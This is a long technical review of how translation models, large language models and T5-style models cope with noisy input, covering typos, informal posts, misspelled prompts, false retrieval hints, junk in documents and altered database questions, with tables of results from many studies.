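### The corpus that did exist

Peters and Martins explain that they needed both tests because they didn't have the ideal test set, which would contain a noisy source, a corrected source and a human translation for each sentence. They wrote that to their knowledge "no such corpus exists", but they were mistaken. *RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) had introduced one for English three months before Peters and Martins posted their paper. The 2021 collection of sentences that Czech users typed into a translation website also has all three parts.

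RoCS-MT contains about 1,900 sentences from Reddit. To find informal posts, Bawden and Sagot searched for spellings such as "ppl", "gr8" and "alot", then selected interesting passages by hand. Bawden, a native English speaker, rewrote each sentence in standard but natural English, keeping acronyms that people don't normally write out, such as "lol". Professional translators translated the rewritten sentences into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian.

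The systems in the 2023 WMT contest translated both versions of every sentence. This table shows COMET scores for English-to-Czech translation on a 100-point scale. GPT-4 received five example translations in its prompt. ONLINE-W is an anonymous online service, and the two CUNI systems come from Charles University in Prague, which trained them only on data that the contest allowed. The losses were calculated from unrounded scores.

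| System | Rewritten source | Original source | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 82.5 | 3.1 |
| NLLB | 83.9 | 79.1 | 4.9 |
| ONLINE-W | 86.5 | 78.2 | 8.2 |
| CUNI-Transformer | 83.1 | 71.9 | 11.2 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 84.0 | 69.4 | 14.6 |

NLLB and CUNI-DocTransformer score almost the same on the rewritten sentences but almost 10 points apart on the originals. Peters and Martins found the same pattern with artificial errors, while these results come from real posts and human reference translations. Their mistake about the corpus therefore doesn't undermine their conclusion. ONLINE-W had the best score on the rewritten sentences, but its score dropped more than NLLB's on the originals, so the best translator of standard text is not always the most robust one.

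Misspellings are only a small part of what separates the two versions. In about 28,000 words, Bawden and Sagot marked 345 with spelling errors and 566 with spellings based on sound, such as "wot". They marked far more changes in capitals (2,122) and punctuation (2,500). They also scored the original sentences by the type of change they contained:

| System | All sentences | Sentences with a spelling error | Sentences with a sound-based spelling |
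| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| NLLB | 79.1 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 69.4 | 58.9 | 52.1 |

The columns cover different sentences, which may vary in difficulty, so only the comparison between systems is reliable. GPT-4's lead over CUNI-DocTransformer grows from 13 points on all sentences to 24 on those with a spelling error and 28 on those with a sound-based spelling.

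In one extreme example, the source begins "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte". Bawden and Sagot print the German translations from eleven systems, and ten of them, including NLLB, copied the stretched words into their output. Only GPT-4 translated them, as "viiiieeeel höflicher" ("much more polite"), with the German word for "much" stretched too.

Bawden and Sagot warn that GPT-4 may have seen the Reddit posts during training. This would probably help it only slightly, since translators wrote the reference translations specially for the test. The choice of metric may be a bigger problem. On the original posts, GPT-4 had a lower BLEU score than other systems, ONLINE-W in particular. The reference translations are in standard language, so a system that keeps the informal style shares fewer words with them.

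### Newer models

The systems in these tests all date from 2020 to 2024. OPUS-MT appeared in 2020, NLLB in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, while Peters and Martins used versions of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and Tower from early 2024. The leading translators of 2026 are several generations newer, so we can infer little about them from the exact slopes, though they are unlikely to be less robust than GPT-3.5.

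Slightly newer small models seem to continue the trend. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, both from 2024, translated three of four social media datasets better than NLLB. On the fourth, NLLB was ahead by up to 10 COMET points because many of the tweets begin with a list of usernames, a difficulty unrelated to spelling. The tests did not include corrected versions of the source texts, so they can't separate resistance to noise from general translation ability. The scores also changed considerably when the prompt told the models how to treat slang, capitals and stretched words.

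Two studies give partial evidence about later models. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, led on short informal posts, while NLLB did poorly. These posts were difficult mostly because of slang and tone, and they received clearly lower scores than longer ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested misspellings directly, but in exam questions instead of translation. Errors in single Korean letters still lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, and by more than missing spaces did.

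## How does robustness vary with model size, instruction tuning and language?

Larger language models usually lose a smaller share of their score to typing errors than smaller ones do, but about as many points. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raises scores without making models more robust. Typing errors do more harm in Hindi than in English or German. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports these results from a test of 18 openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

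### Typing errors that follow the keyboard

Liu and colleagues wrote a program called MulTypo, which imitates the mistakes people make on a physical keyboard. It supports 12 languages and works as follows:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen typo rate. At a rate of 10%, a 20-word sentence gets two errors.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word. Numbers are off limits, because changing one could change the right answer.
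3. It picks a position in the word, never the first letter and more often one near the end.
4. It replaces, deletes or swaps a letter (28.25% of the time each) or inserts one (15.25%). A replacement comes from the next key to the left or right, and a swap needs two letters typed with different hands.

MulTypo can turn "doctor" into "doctro", because a touch typist types "o" with the right hand and "r" with the left, but it can't turn "doctor" into "dotcor", because a touch typist types both "c" and "t" with the left hand.

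To test whether MulTypo's errors look natural, Liu and colleagues showed people 30 sentences in their language. Half contained MulTypo's errors, and half contained the same four kinds of error made without regard to the keyboard layout. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo also did better in German, French, Greek, Hindi and Russian. In Arabic it did slightly worse (6.0 compared with 6.6), so the Arabic results below need some caution. Two thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, which few people would reach when typing, so people probably judged some sentences unnatural because they had so many errors.

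Typos that ignored the keyboard layout harmed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's performance in maths and reading comprehension significantly more than MulTypo's realistic ones did. In translation, the difference was significant only at a typo rate of 70%. Liu and colleagues suggest that realistic typos did less harm because the models' training text already contained them.

### Translation and tasks that need only a label

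The models came from three families: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Each model did five tasks:

- FLORES-200 asks for translations into and from English.
- XNLI tests natural language inference. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Belebele asks multiple-choice questions about a short passage.
- MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
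- MGSM consists of maths problems in words, which the model solves step by step.

Translation scores fell in all three families, and kept falling as the typo rate rose from 10% to 40% to 70%. Translations from English degraded less than translations into English, especially for languages such as Armenian and Georgian. The typos are in the source, so this suggests the models handle misspelled English better than misspelled Georgian. This result is consistent with Peters and Martins' finding that Tower, which is based on a mostly English model, was more robust to swapped letters than NLLB only when the source was English.

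Part of the gap may come from the test, however, because Liu and colleagues stopped every translation after 100 tokens. Many tokenizers split Georgian and Armenian into several tokens per word, so a translation into these languages may have been cut short whether or not the source had typos. That would lower the clean score and make translation from English look more robust than it is.

Typos lowered natural language inference scores much less. Qwen's score hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. A translator has to convey every word, but here the model can often find the right label from the words it can still read. Guessing also gets about a third of the answers right, so a weak model's score can't fall much further.

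Typos can still hurt performance on tasks that need only a short answer. On Belebele, where the model picks one of four options, Qwen's score fell from over 50 to about 45 at a typo rate of 10%. Belebele's questions may depend on one detail of the passage, which a typo can hide. Qwen's maths score also fell sharply, from about 40 on clean problems to about 27 at a typo rate of 70%.

### Does size help?

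This table covers the instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%. The clean scores and the points lost are calculated from the other two columns, which Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Score with typos | Relative loss | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 1 billion | 23.8 | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma | 4 billion | 51.4 | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
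| Gemma | 12 billion | 61.4 | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 18.0 | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 31.7 | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo | 13 billion | 38.5 | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen | 1.7 billion | 29.5 | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen | 4 billion | 48.5 | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen | 8 billion | 50.0 | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The scores are averages over all five tasks and all languages, so they don't show what size does for translation in particular.

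Liu and colleagues write in their discussion of the table that larger models are more robust, but in their conclusion they write only that larger models are not necessarily more robust. The relative losses support the first statement for Gemma and OLMo, where the largest model's relative loss was less than half the smallest model's, but not for Qwen. The losses in points support the second statement, because the largest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as many points as the smallest, and the largest Qwen model lost more than the smallest.

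### Three measures, three rankings

The absolute loss is the clean score minus the noisy score, and the relative loss divides this by the clean score. Peters and Martins' slope summarises the absolute losses at several noise levels and gives most weight to the heaviest noise. Three invented models show how far these measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
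| Clean score | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Score at 10% typos | 18 | 57 | 35 |
| Score at 40% typos | 12 | 48 | 33 |
| Score at 70% typos | 6 | 39 | 31 |
| Absolute loss at 10% | **2** | 3 | 5 |
| Relative loss at 10% | 10% | **5%** | 12.5% |
| Slope | −20.0 | −30.0 | **−14.5** |

For example, the slope for model C is −(0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.7 × 9) / (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49) ≈ −14.5. Each model ranks first on one measure (in bold). Model B is the best choice because it has the highest score at every noise level, even though its slope is the steepest.

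Absolute loss is misleading for comparing models with very different clean scores, such as the small and large versions of Gemma, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. Relative loss also understates the damage to weak models when a test allows guessing. On questions with four options, a model that scores 35 is only 10 points above chance. If typos lower its score to 33, it loses 6% of its score but 20% of its advantage over chance. A model that falls from 75 to 73 loses 3% of its score and 4% of its advantage. Size is therefore more likely to improve robustness in Gemma and OLMo than the absolute losses suggest.

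The table still doesn't isolate the effect of size, since developers may also train their larger models on more or better data. Earlier comparisons of translation models also gave mixed results. NLLB was far more robust to misspellings than an M2M-100 model of almost the same size, and the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated more often than the medium one in languages with little training data.

### Instruction tuning

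Liu and colleagues tested nine base models, which have only been pretrained, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The tuned versions scored higher on clean text, but at typo rates of 10% and 40% they often lost at least as many points as the base models. At the 40% rate, Gemma's tuned models fell from about 48 to 33 on maths, losing almost a third of their score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make models more brittle, but this again relies on the absolute drop in score, and a base model that solves few problems can't lose 15 points. The results are good evidence that tuning leaves the weakness in place, but weak evidence that tuning makes it worse. Tuning probably doesn't help because the requests used for it are mostly free of errors.

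Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help either. The performance gap between clean and misspelled input stayed almost the same with zero, one, three or five examples.

### Which languages suffer most?

The next table gives the relative loss at a 10% typo rate for the eight languages that appear in at least three of the tests. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
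| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Gemma's English score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when the text had typos. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so chance alone can probably move the averages in the table by about a point, and differences that small are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues write that English is consistently the most robust language, but with Qwen, four of the other seven languages lost a smaller share of their scores than English did.

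The languages were also not all tested on the same tasks. Bengali looks more fragile than it would on equal terms because it isn't in XNLI, the task that typos harm least. Greek is missing from MGSM, one of the tasks that typos harm most, so it probably looks more robust than it would otherwise. English, German, French, Arabic and Hindi appear in all five tasks, so they give the fairest comparison. Among these, Hindi lost the largest share in two model families and came within 0.3 percentage points of the largest in the third. Arabic was clearly weaker than the European languages only in Gemma.

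The OLMo models were trained mostly on English text and scored only 20.3 in Bengali without any typos, so their small drop when typos were added is not evidence of robustness.

The Russian results are harder to explain, because typos lowered Gemma's score by 12% and OLMo's by 16% even though there is plenty of Russian text to train on. Liu and colleagues think that models are most robust in languages that have a lot of training data and use the Latin alphabet. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole reason, since Qwen's score fell less in Russian than in English.

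The robustness of large commercial models also depends on the language. Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions in English and Yorùbá, a West African language. As the noise increased, answers got worse gradually in English and much faster in Yorùbá. At 40% noise, GPT-4o's comprehension rating in Yorùbá had fallen by more than half. A language model gave these ratings, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

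### Errors in the instructions

A user's instruction to a large language model can also contain errors. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) took four prompts that teams had used at WMT in 2024 and added errors typical of English learners or people writing in a hurry. "Translate this", for example, became "Tranzlate dhiss". They left the source text and the language names in the prompts unchanged. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then translated from Czech to Ukrainian and from English to German and Chinese.

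For each type of error, one study calculated the correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original. A high correlation means that quality falls steadily as the prompt becomes more damaged.

| Type of error in the prompt | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Random letter errors | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings | 0.49 |
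| Learner's wording with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learner's wording | 0.18 |

Misspellings did more harm than simplified wording, and one of the four prompts worked better after a simplification. But a correlation measures how consistently scores decline, not how steeply, so a prompt whose score slipped very slightly at each step could still have a correlation close to 1. In absolute terms, most realistic errors mattered less than the choice of prompt, and a good prompt with a few misspellings could beat a poor one without any.

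The translations themselves changed little. Schmidtová and colleagues read the lowest-scoring outputs and found that most had lost points because the models had not followed instructions. The models repeated the source text, added remarks such as "here is your translation", or wrote in the wrong language. GPT-4o mini was the exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Added remarks are easy for a reader to skip but become a problem when a program publishes the output automatically.

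Automatic metrics measure these failures poorly. COMET can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian, but it lowers the score of a good translation if the model adds an extra sentence.

Schmidtová and colleagues also made the instructions in some prompts unreadable. One prompt began "Reaajaky fgo trormm", followed by the correct language names and the source sentence. The models still often translated the sentence, though Llama 3.1 treated one such instruction as a secret code and output its meaning as "Fantastical life line gone". The models probably succeed because their training data contains many texts laid out as a language name, a sentence, another language name and the translation, which makes the instruction almost unnecessary.

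### Wrong information from a lookup

Some translation systems use retrieval, looking up difficult expressions and adding what they find to the prompt. False information added this way does far more harm than a misspelled instruction, because it changes what the model writes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Cracks*, measured this harm using idioms in ten translation directions, with 200 sentences for each. They gave the models a hint about each idiom's meaning and varied how wrong the hint was.

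A language model rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom's meaning, from 0 (the opposite meaning) to 3 (perfect). For three of the language pairs, Sun and colleagues compared these ratings with those of linguists. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.92, while COMET's was between 0.32 and 0.57. The table shows the average ratings, with a Finnish idiom as an example:

| Hint | Example | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3 with reasoning |
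| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct, words out of order | drain the down | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal, one noun changed | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models easily corrected a hint whose words were out of order, but followed a hint with the opposite meaning. Greater size did not protect against opposite hints. The larger Qwen2.5 model did better without a hint, but both models fell to 0.8 when given an opposite one.

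Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, was vulnerable too. Without a hint, it scored 2.4 on French idioms, so it already knew many of them. An opposite hint lowered its score to 1.2. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 1.5 to 0.7 on the same idioms. Claude lost more points because it started from a higher score, but its translations were still better than Qwen's.

Reasoning before answering made the problem worse. In one example, Qwen3 received the French for "I have goosebumps" with a hint that the idiom meant "to feel indifferent". Its reasoning noted the contradiction but concluded that it had to use the hint because the user had told it to. It then translated the sentence as "I feel indifferent". Sun and colleagues call this rationalising, but it could equally be obedience, since the model had recognised the right meaning but not used it. A prompt that warned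 that hints may be wrong might have given a different result.

Sun and colleagues also report that models rely more on hints in languages with little training data. They measured how often a translation contained something from the hint that was missing from the model's translation without it. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model, correct hints had this effect in 85% of Hindi sentences and 67% of French ones. But a correct hint adds nothing when the model can already translate the idiom, as it more often can in French. With opposite hints, the rates were much closer, at 74% and 68%. The gap with correct hints therefore probably reflects how many idioms the model could already translate more than how readily it relied on hints.

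The same weakness appears with glossaries of technical terms. When Sun and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen2.5 model opposite meanings for terms in an English-to-Czech test, its rating fell from 2.3 to 1.2.

Training a model to resist false hints can also make it more likely to ignore correct ones. Sun and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5 model on opposite hints paired with correct translations. Ratings of its French idiom translations then rose from 0.7 to 1.8 with opposite hints but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 with correct hints. In Hindi, where the model knew fewer idioms and needed the hints more, ratings rose less with opposite hints (0.3 to 0.8) and fell more with correct ones (2.1 to 1.7).

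A newer approach lets the model decide when to look something up. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for the quality of its final translation, whether or not it had used a lookup. On English idioms translated into Chinese, the model used a lookup for 77% of sentences and scored 48.3 BLEU, compared with 44.4 for a version that never used one and 44.5 for one that always did. From Chinese to English, it used a lookup for only 31% of sentences and scored 24.6, barely above the version that never used one (24.4) but clearly above the one that always did (22.5). Fewer lookups mean fewer chances to receive bad information, but a model trained this way could still rely on a false entry when it does look something up.

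## Are T5-style models robust in summarisation, question answering and database queries?

Corrupting or rewording the input makes T5-style models less accurate at summarisation, question answering and database queries. For example, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model wrote correct database queries for 69% of questions, but for only 57% after small changes to the question or the database. Larger models usually keep more of their correct answers, but not for every task or kind of change. Most of the evidence comes from studies published between 2021 and 2023.

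### One format for every task

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another. A short prefix specifies the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should output "Das ist gut." It also produces summaries, answers and even similarity ratings, such as "2.6", as text. Developers can therefore use the same network, training procedure and decoding method for every task. However, this design does not force the output to be a valid answer or query.

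During pretraining, the model fills gaps in web text. A program removes 15% of the tokens and puts a marker in each gap. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the model might receive "Thank you ___ me to your party ___ week". It has to write "for inviting" for the first gap and "last" for the second.

Pretraining T5 to fill gaps in text could help it handle damaged input, because the model learns to work out missing words from their context, as a reader does with a badly misspelled word. But markers show the model where the gaps are, while nothing marks the error in "Thank you for inivting me". *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model pretrained only on this task has never seen natural text without gap markers.

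Raffel and colleagues also tried corrupting text without marking the changes. In one version, they replaced some words with random ones (producing "party apple week") and trained the model to write out the original sentence. Leaving out the random words made little difference to the scores, so the final method doesn't use them. But all the tests used clean text, so they don't show which method prepares a model better for errors. The random words also made up only about 1.5% of the tokens, which may be too few to have much effect.

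The training text may also affect robustness. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or any obscene words. This filtering probably removed a lot of casual writing, though ordinary pages with a few misspellings would have passed.

### Reading bytes in question answering

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) compared two multilingual relatives of T5. The mT5 model reads and writes subword tokens, while ByT5 reads and writes the bytes in which computers store text, so each English letter is one symbol. Both come in five sizes, from 300 million to 12.9 billion parameters.

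The noise test used TyDiQA-GoldP, a multilingual set of questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers added five kinds of noise to the questions and passages but left the correct answers unchanged, so the model had to find a damaged answer in the passage and write it correctly. Scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

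| Noise | mT5 | ByT5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| Each character deleted with a 10% chance | 61.3 | 68.2 |
| Each character repeated one to three times with a 20% chance | 75.8 | 84.7 |
| Capitals with spaces between the letters | 57.6 | 82.9 |
| All capitals | 77.3 | 87.2 |
| Random capitals | 71.0 | 87.5 |

Random capitals barely affected ByT5's score but lowered mT5's by 14 points. Deleted letters were the exception, lowering ByT5's score by 19.5 points and mT5's by 24. The other kinds of noise leave every letter in place, so a model that processes individual letters can learn to undo them, whereas deletions remove information. At a 10% deletion rate, almost half of all six-letter words lose at least one letter. Some of the drop therefore reflects missing information rather than a weakness in the model, since even a careful reader might not be able to restore a letter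 missing from an unfamiliar name.

Both models had been trained on questions with the same kind of noise, which makes the test easier than real use. Xue and colleagues tested unfamiliar noise only on a task with three possible labels, because they thought it unreasonable to expect a model that had always copied its answers from a passage to start correcting them. On the labelling task, both models' scores usually fell further when the noise was new to them, so the scores of a question-answering model trained on clean text would probably fall further than the table shows.

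The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reading bytes, because ByT5's encoder is three times as deep as its decoder, while mT5's encoder and decoder are equally deep. When Xue and colleagues gave mT5 a deeper encoder, its score on clean text rose from 85.3 to 87.1. They don't report that version's scores on noisy text, so the deeper encoder might explain some of ByT5's robustness.

The clean scores match those of the models with 1.2 billion parameters, so the noise test does not show how size affects robustness. On a test of questions about tweets, which covered all five sizes, ByT5 beat mT5 by 11 points at the smallest size and by 1 point at the largest. ByT5's lead also shrank, from 27 points to 9, on a reading test that requires arithmetic, so the smaller gap on tweets may have little to do with large subword models learning to cope with noisy, informal text.

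ByT5 is robust, but it took 3.7 to 6.4 times as long as mT5 to summarise news articles. It processes text as bytes, and a text has several times as many bytes as subword tokens.

### Junk in documents

Summarisers often receive text extracted automatically from web pages or chats, with advertisements, links or code mixed in. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, tested this kind of noise on PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model pretrained for summarisation. They did not test T5 and caution that their results may not carry over to it, but the two models have similar designs.

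They inserted lines of Python code, emojis, web addresses or random sentences from the web between the sentences of each document. They used four datasets: XSum (news articles with one-sentence summaries), CNN/DailyMail (news articles with longer summaries), SAMSum (chats) and a set of Reddit posts. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality fell almost steadily as they added noise.

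At the highest level, half of the tokens were noise. This table gives the points lost at that level, averaged over the four kinds of noise:

| Collection | 50 million parameters | 200 million | 500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | 10.3 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| SAMSum | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Reddit | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On XSum, the largest model's score fell a quarter as much as the smallest model's, but on the Reddit posts it fell more, both in absolute terms and as a share of the clean score (19% compared with 17%). Krishna and colleagues conclude that larger models are not more robust in general, and the table supports this.

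The kind of noise also matters. On XSum, code lowered the largest model's score by 1.4 points, while random sentences lowered it by 6.3. On SAMSum, random sentences lowered the largest model's score by 11.3 points and the smallest model's by 10.8. A larger model may be better at ignoring text that is obviously out of place, such as code, but a random sentence could seem to belong. A person might also mention the unrelated material in a summary if it made up half of the document, so the losses from random sentences are weaker evidence of a fault than those from code.

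Some failures were obvious. When the XSum articles contained code, the 200-million-parameter model summarised 145 of them with a single full stop, compared with one of the clean articles. It summarised another 62 as "All images are copyrighted." That sentence was the reference summary for 39 training articles, presumably because of faulty extraction from web pages. Translation models can fail in the same way. In one case, deleting four letters from a passage about an election led a model to translate it as a notice about website comments.

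The noise could harm the summary by distorting the encoder's vectors for the real words or by drawing the decoder's attention to the noise itself. To separate these effects, Krishna and colleagues ran the encoder on the whole noisy document, then deleted the vectors for the noise before the decoder started. This recovered some of the loss on XSum and SAMSum, so attention to the noise was part of the problem there. It recovered nothing on CNN/DailyMail, and on the Reddit posts it made summaries worse with two of the four kinds of noise. Distortion in the encoder therefore seems to cause much of the damage.

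### Summaries that read well but are wrong

Misspellings can cause errors that are much harder to notice. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, tested BART, another pretrained encoder-decoder model. One of their source texts reports that European and Mediterranean ministers had "gathered here under heavy security" for a conference. BART's summary was correct until the researchers changed "conference" to "confecence". It then became "eu mediterranean ministers meet in greece under heavy security", although the source never mentions Greece.

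In another case, President Obama was asking voters to support "his government's economic policies". When the researchers replaced "government" with "party", the summary said that Obama "urges voters to back gop economic policies". GOP is a nickname for the Republicans, the opposing party. "Party" occurred with "gop" six times as often as "government" did, which may be why the model chose "gop".

Chen and colleagues also inserted misspellings from the lists that Belinkov and Bisk had collected, which clearly lowered BART's scores. Adversarially replacing a single word in each short news text lowered one summariser's score by 4 ROUGE-1 points. They found that summaries of short documents were more vulnerable than summaries of long ones, probably because the same information appears elsewhere in a long document.

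*Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) tested T5 itself, though only its smallest version. It measured how often a document's first sentence still appeared in the summary after small edits to its letters. BART was the most sensitive, followed by T5 and PEGASUS. But a summary can omit the first sentence and still be good, so this is only indirect evidence about quality.

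### Questions for a database

A text-to-SQL model takes a question and the names of a database's tables and columns, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program can run the query and check whether it returns the same result as the correct one, without using a similarity score such as ROUGE. A wrong query can occasionally return the right result by luck, but the test doesn't penalise models for writing a correct query differently, which they often do. *SQLStructEval* (2026) reports that rewording a question changed the usual structure of GPT-5-mini's query for 180 of 200 questions, and of Gemini 3 Pro's for 39 of them.

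Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, tested 17 kinds of change on about 15,000 examples. Three alter the database and nine reword the question. The other five alter what the question asks, for instance from the "3 youngest winners" to the 5 youngest. In those cases the correct query changes too, so a model that ignored the edit would fail. The table shows the percentage of correct queries before and after the changes:

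| Change | T5-Base (220 million) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-3B (3 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 51.1 → 22.8 | 64.0 → 36.7 | 69.5 → 42.9 |
| Wording of the question | 53.9 → 40.3 | 63.6 → 50.9 | 68.2 → 54.9 |
| Meaning of the question | 56.9 → 51.8 | 65.5 → 64.7 | 70.9 → 69.5 |
| All 17 kinds | 54.3 → 40.6 | 64.2 → 52.4 | 69.2 → 57.1 |

All three models lost 12 to 14 points overall, but the larger ones kept a higher share of their initially correct queries correct (66.9% for T5-Base, 76.4% for T5-Large and 78.5% for T5-3B). Most of that improvement came between T5-Base and T5-Large, and T5-3B, which is four times the size of T5-Large, added only about 2 percentage points. These shares are lower than the ratio of the overall scores after and before the change (57.1 / 69.2 ≈ 83% for T5-3B) because a model also gets some questions right only after the change, and those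 gains partly offset its losses in the overall score.

The averages hide large differences between individual changes. This table gives the points lost for some of them:

| Change | Example | T5-Base | T5-Large | T5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Column stores equivalent data | "age" becomes "birthyear" | 38.5 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Synonym for a column name | "country" becomes "nation" | 23.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
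| Abbreviated column name | "ranking-points" becomes "rank-pts" | 22.9 | 22.0 | 15.3 |
| Synonym for a value in the question | "USA" becomes "US" | 19.5 | 23.9 | 28.2 |
| General rewording | "What is" becomes "Show me your data on" | 6.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Model size clearly helped with abbreviations, raising the share of queries that stayed correct from 41% to 72%. It barely helped with synonyms for values, where the share was 49%, 55% and 53%. General rewording did much less harm than changing a word that also appears in the database. Chang and colleagues think these models rely heavily on matching words in the question to words in the database. A misspelling would break such a match too, though none of the 17 changes is a spelling error.

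Chang and colleagues also compared Codex, a decoder-only OpenAI model trained on computer code, with PICARD, a version of T5-3B with extra help in matching values and a check that keeps the query grammatical. Codex withstood changes to the database better, falling from 72.6% to 60.7% while PICARD fell from 78.9% to 55.0%. PICARD did better when only the wording of the question changed. They suggest that Codex had seen many databases with abbreviated names in its training data. T5 had probably seen far fewer, because its developers removed every web page that contained a curly bracket to exclude code.

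Rewording a question without changing its meaning is difficult. When Chang and colleagues paid people to rephrase 100 questions five times each, only 270 of the 500 new versions kept the original meaning. They therefore had people who knew SQL check the reworded questions in their test.

### Which tasks are most exposed?

How much errors in the source harm the output depends partly on how many of the source's words the task uses. If errors hit 10% of words at random and an answer depends on three words, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them is damaged (1 − 0.9³). For a database query that depends on ten, the chance is 65%, though not every damaged word causes a failure. Summarisation uses few of the words in a long document, and important facts often appear more than once.

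The three tasks also differ in which errors a user would notice:

| Task | What the output depends on | An error users would notice | An error they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | The question and a few words of the passage | An answer with missing letters | Another name from the passage |
| Summarisation | The main points of the document | A single full stop | A meeting placed in Greece |
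| Database query | Most of the question, and the column names | A query that the database rejects | A valid query with a wrong condition |

After a "birthyear" column replaced "age", PICARD's query still sorted singers by "age". If that column no longer exists, the database returns an error and the user knows something went wrong. In another case, a true-or-false column called "is_dog" replaced the column for pet type. To count the dogs owned by female students, PICARD's query selected rows where "is_dog" was "D". That query would probably run and return zero, and a user might believe the result.

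Summaries may be the riskiest in this respect because people read them instead of the source, whereas a reader who gets an answer from a short passage can check it in seconds.

### Newer models

Recent text-to-SQL studies mostly use decoder-only models, which are more accurate but still sensitive to changes. *VCoT-SQL* (2026) repeats the 17 tests, and its best system fell from 87.1% to 78.3%, a loss of 9 points compared with 12 for T5-3B. Changes to the database again caused the largest losses. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), reworded questions lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 77.4% to 65.2% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 77.1% to 66.9%. These losses are close to T5-3B's 13-point loss on reworded questions, although the rewordings were different.

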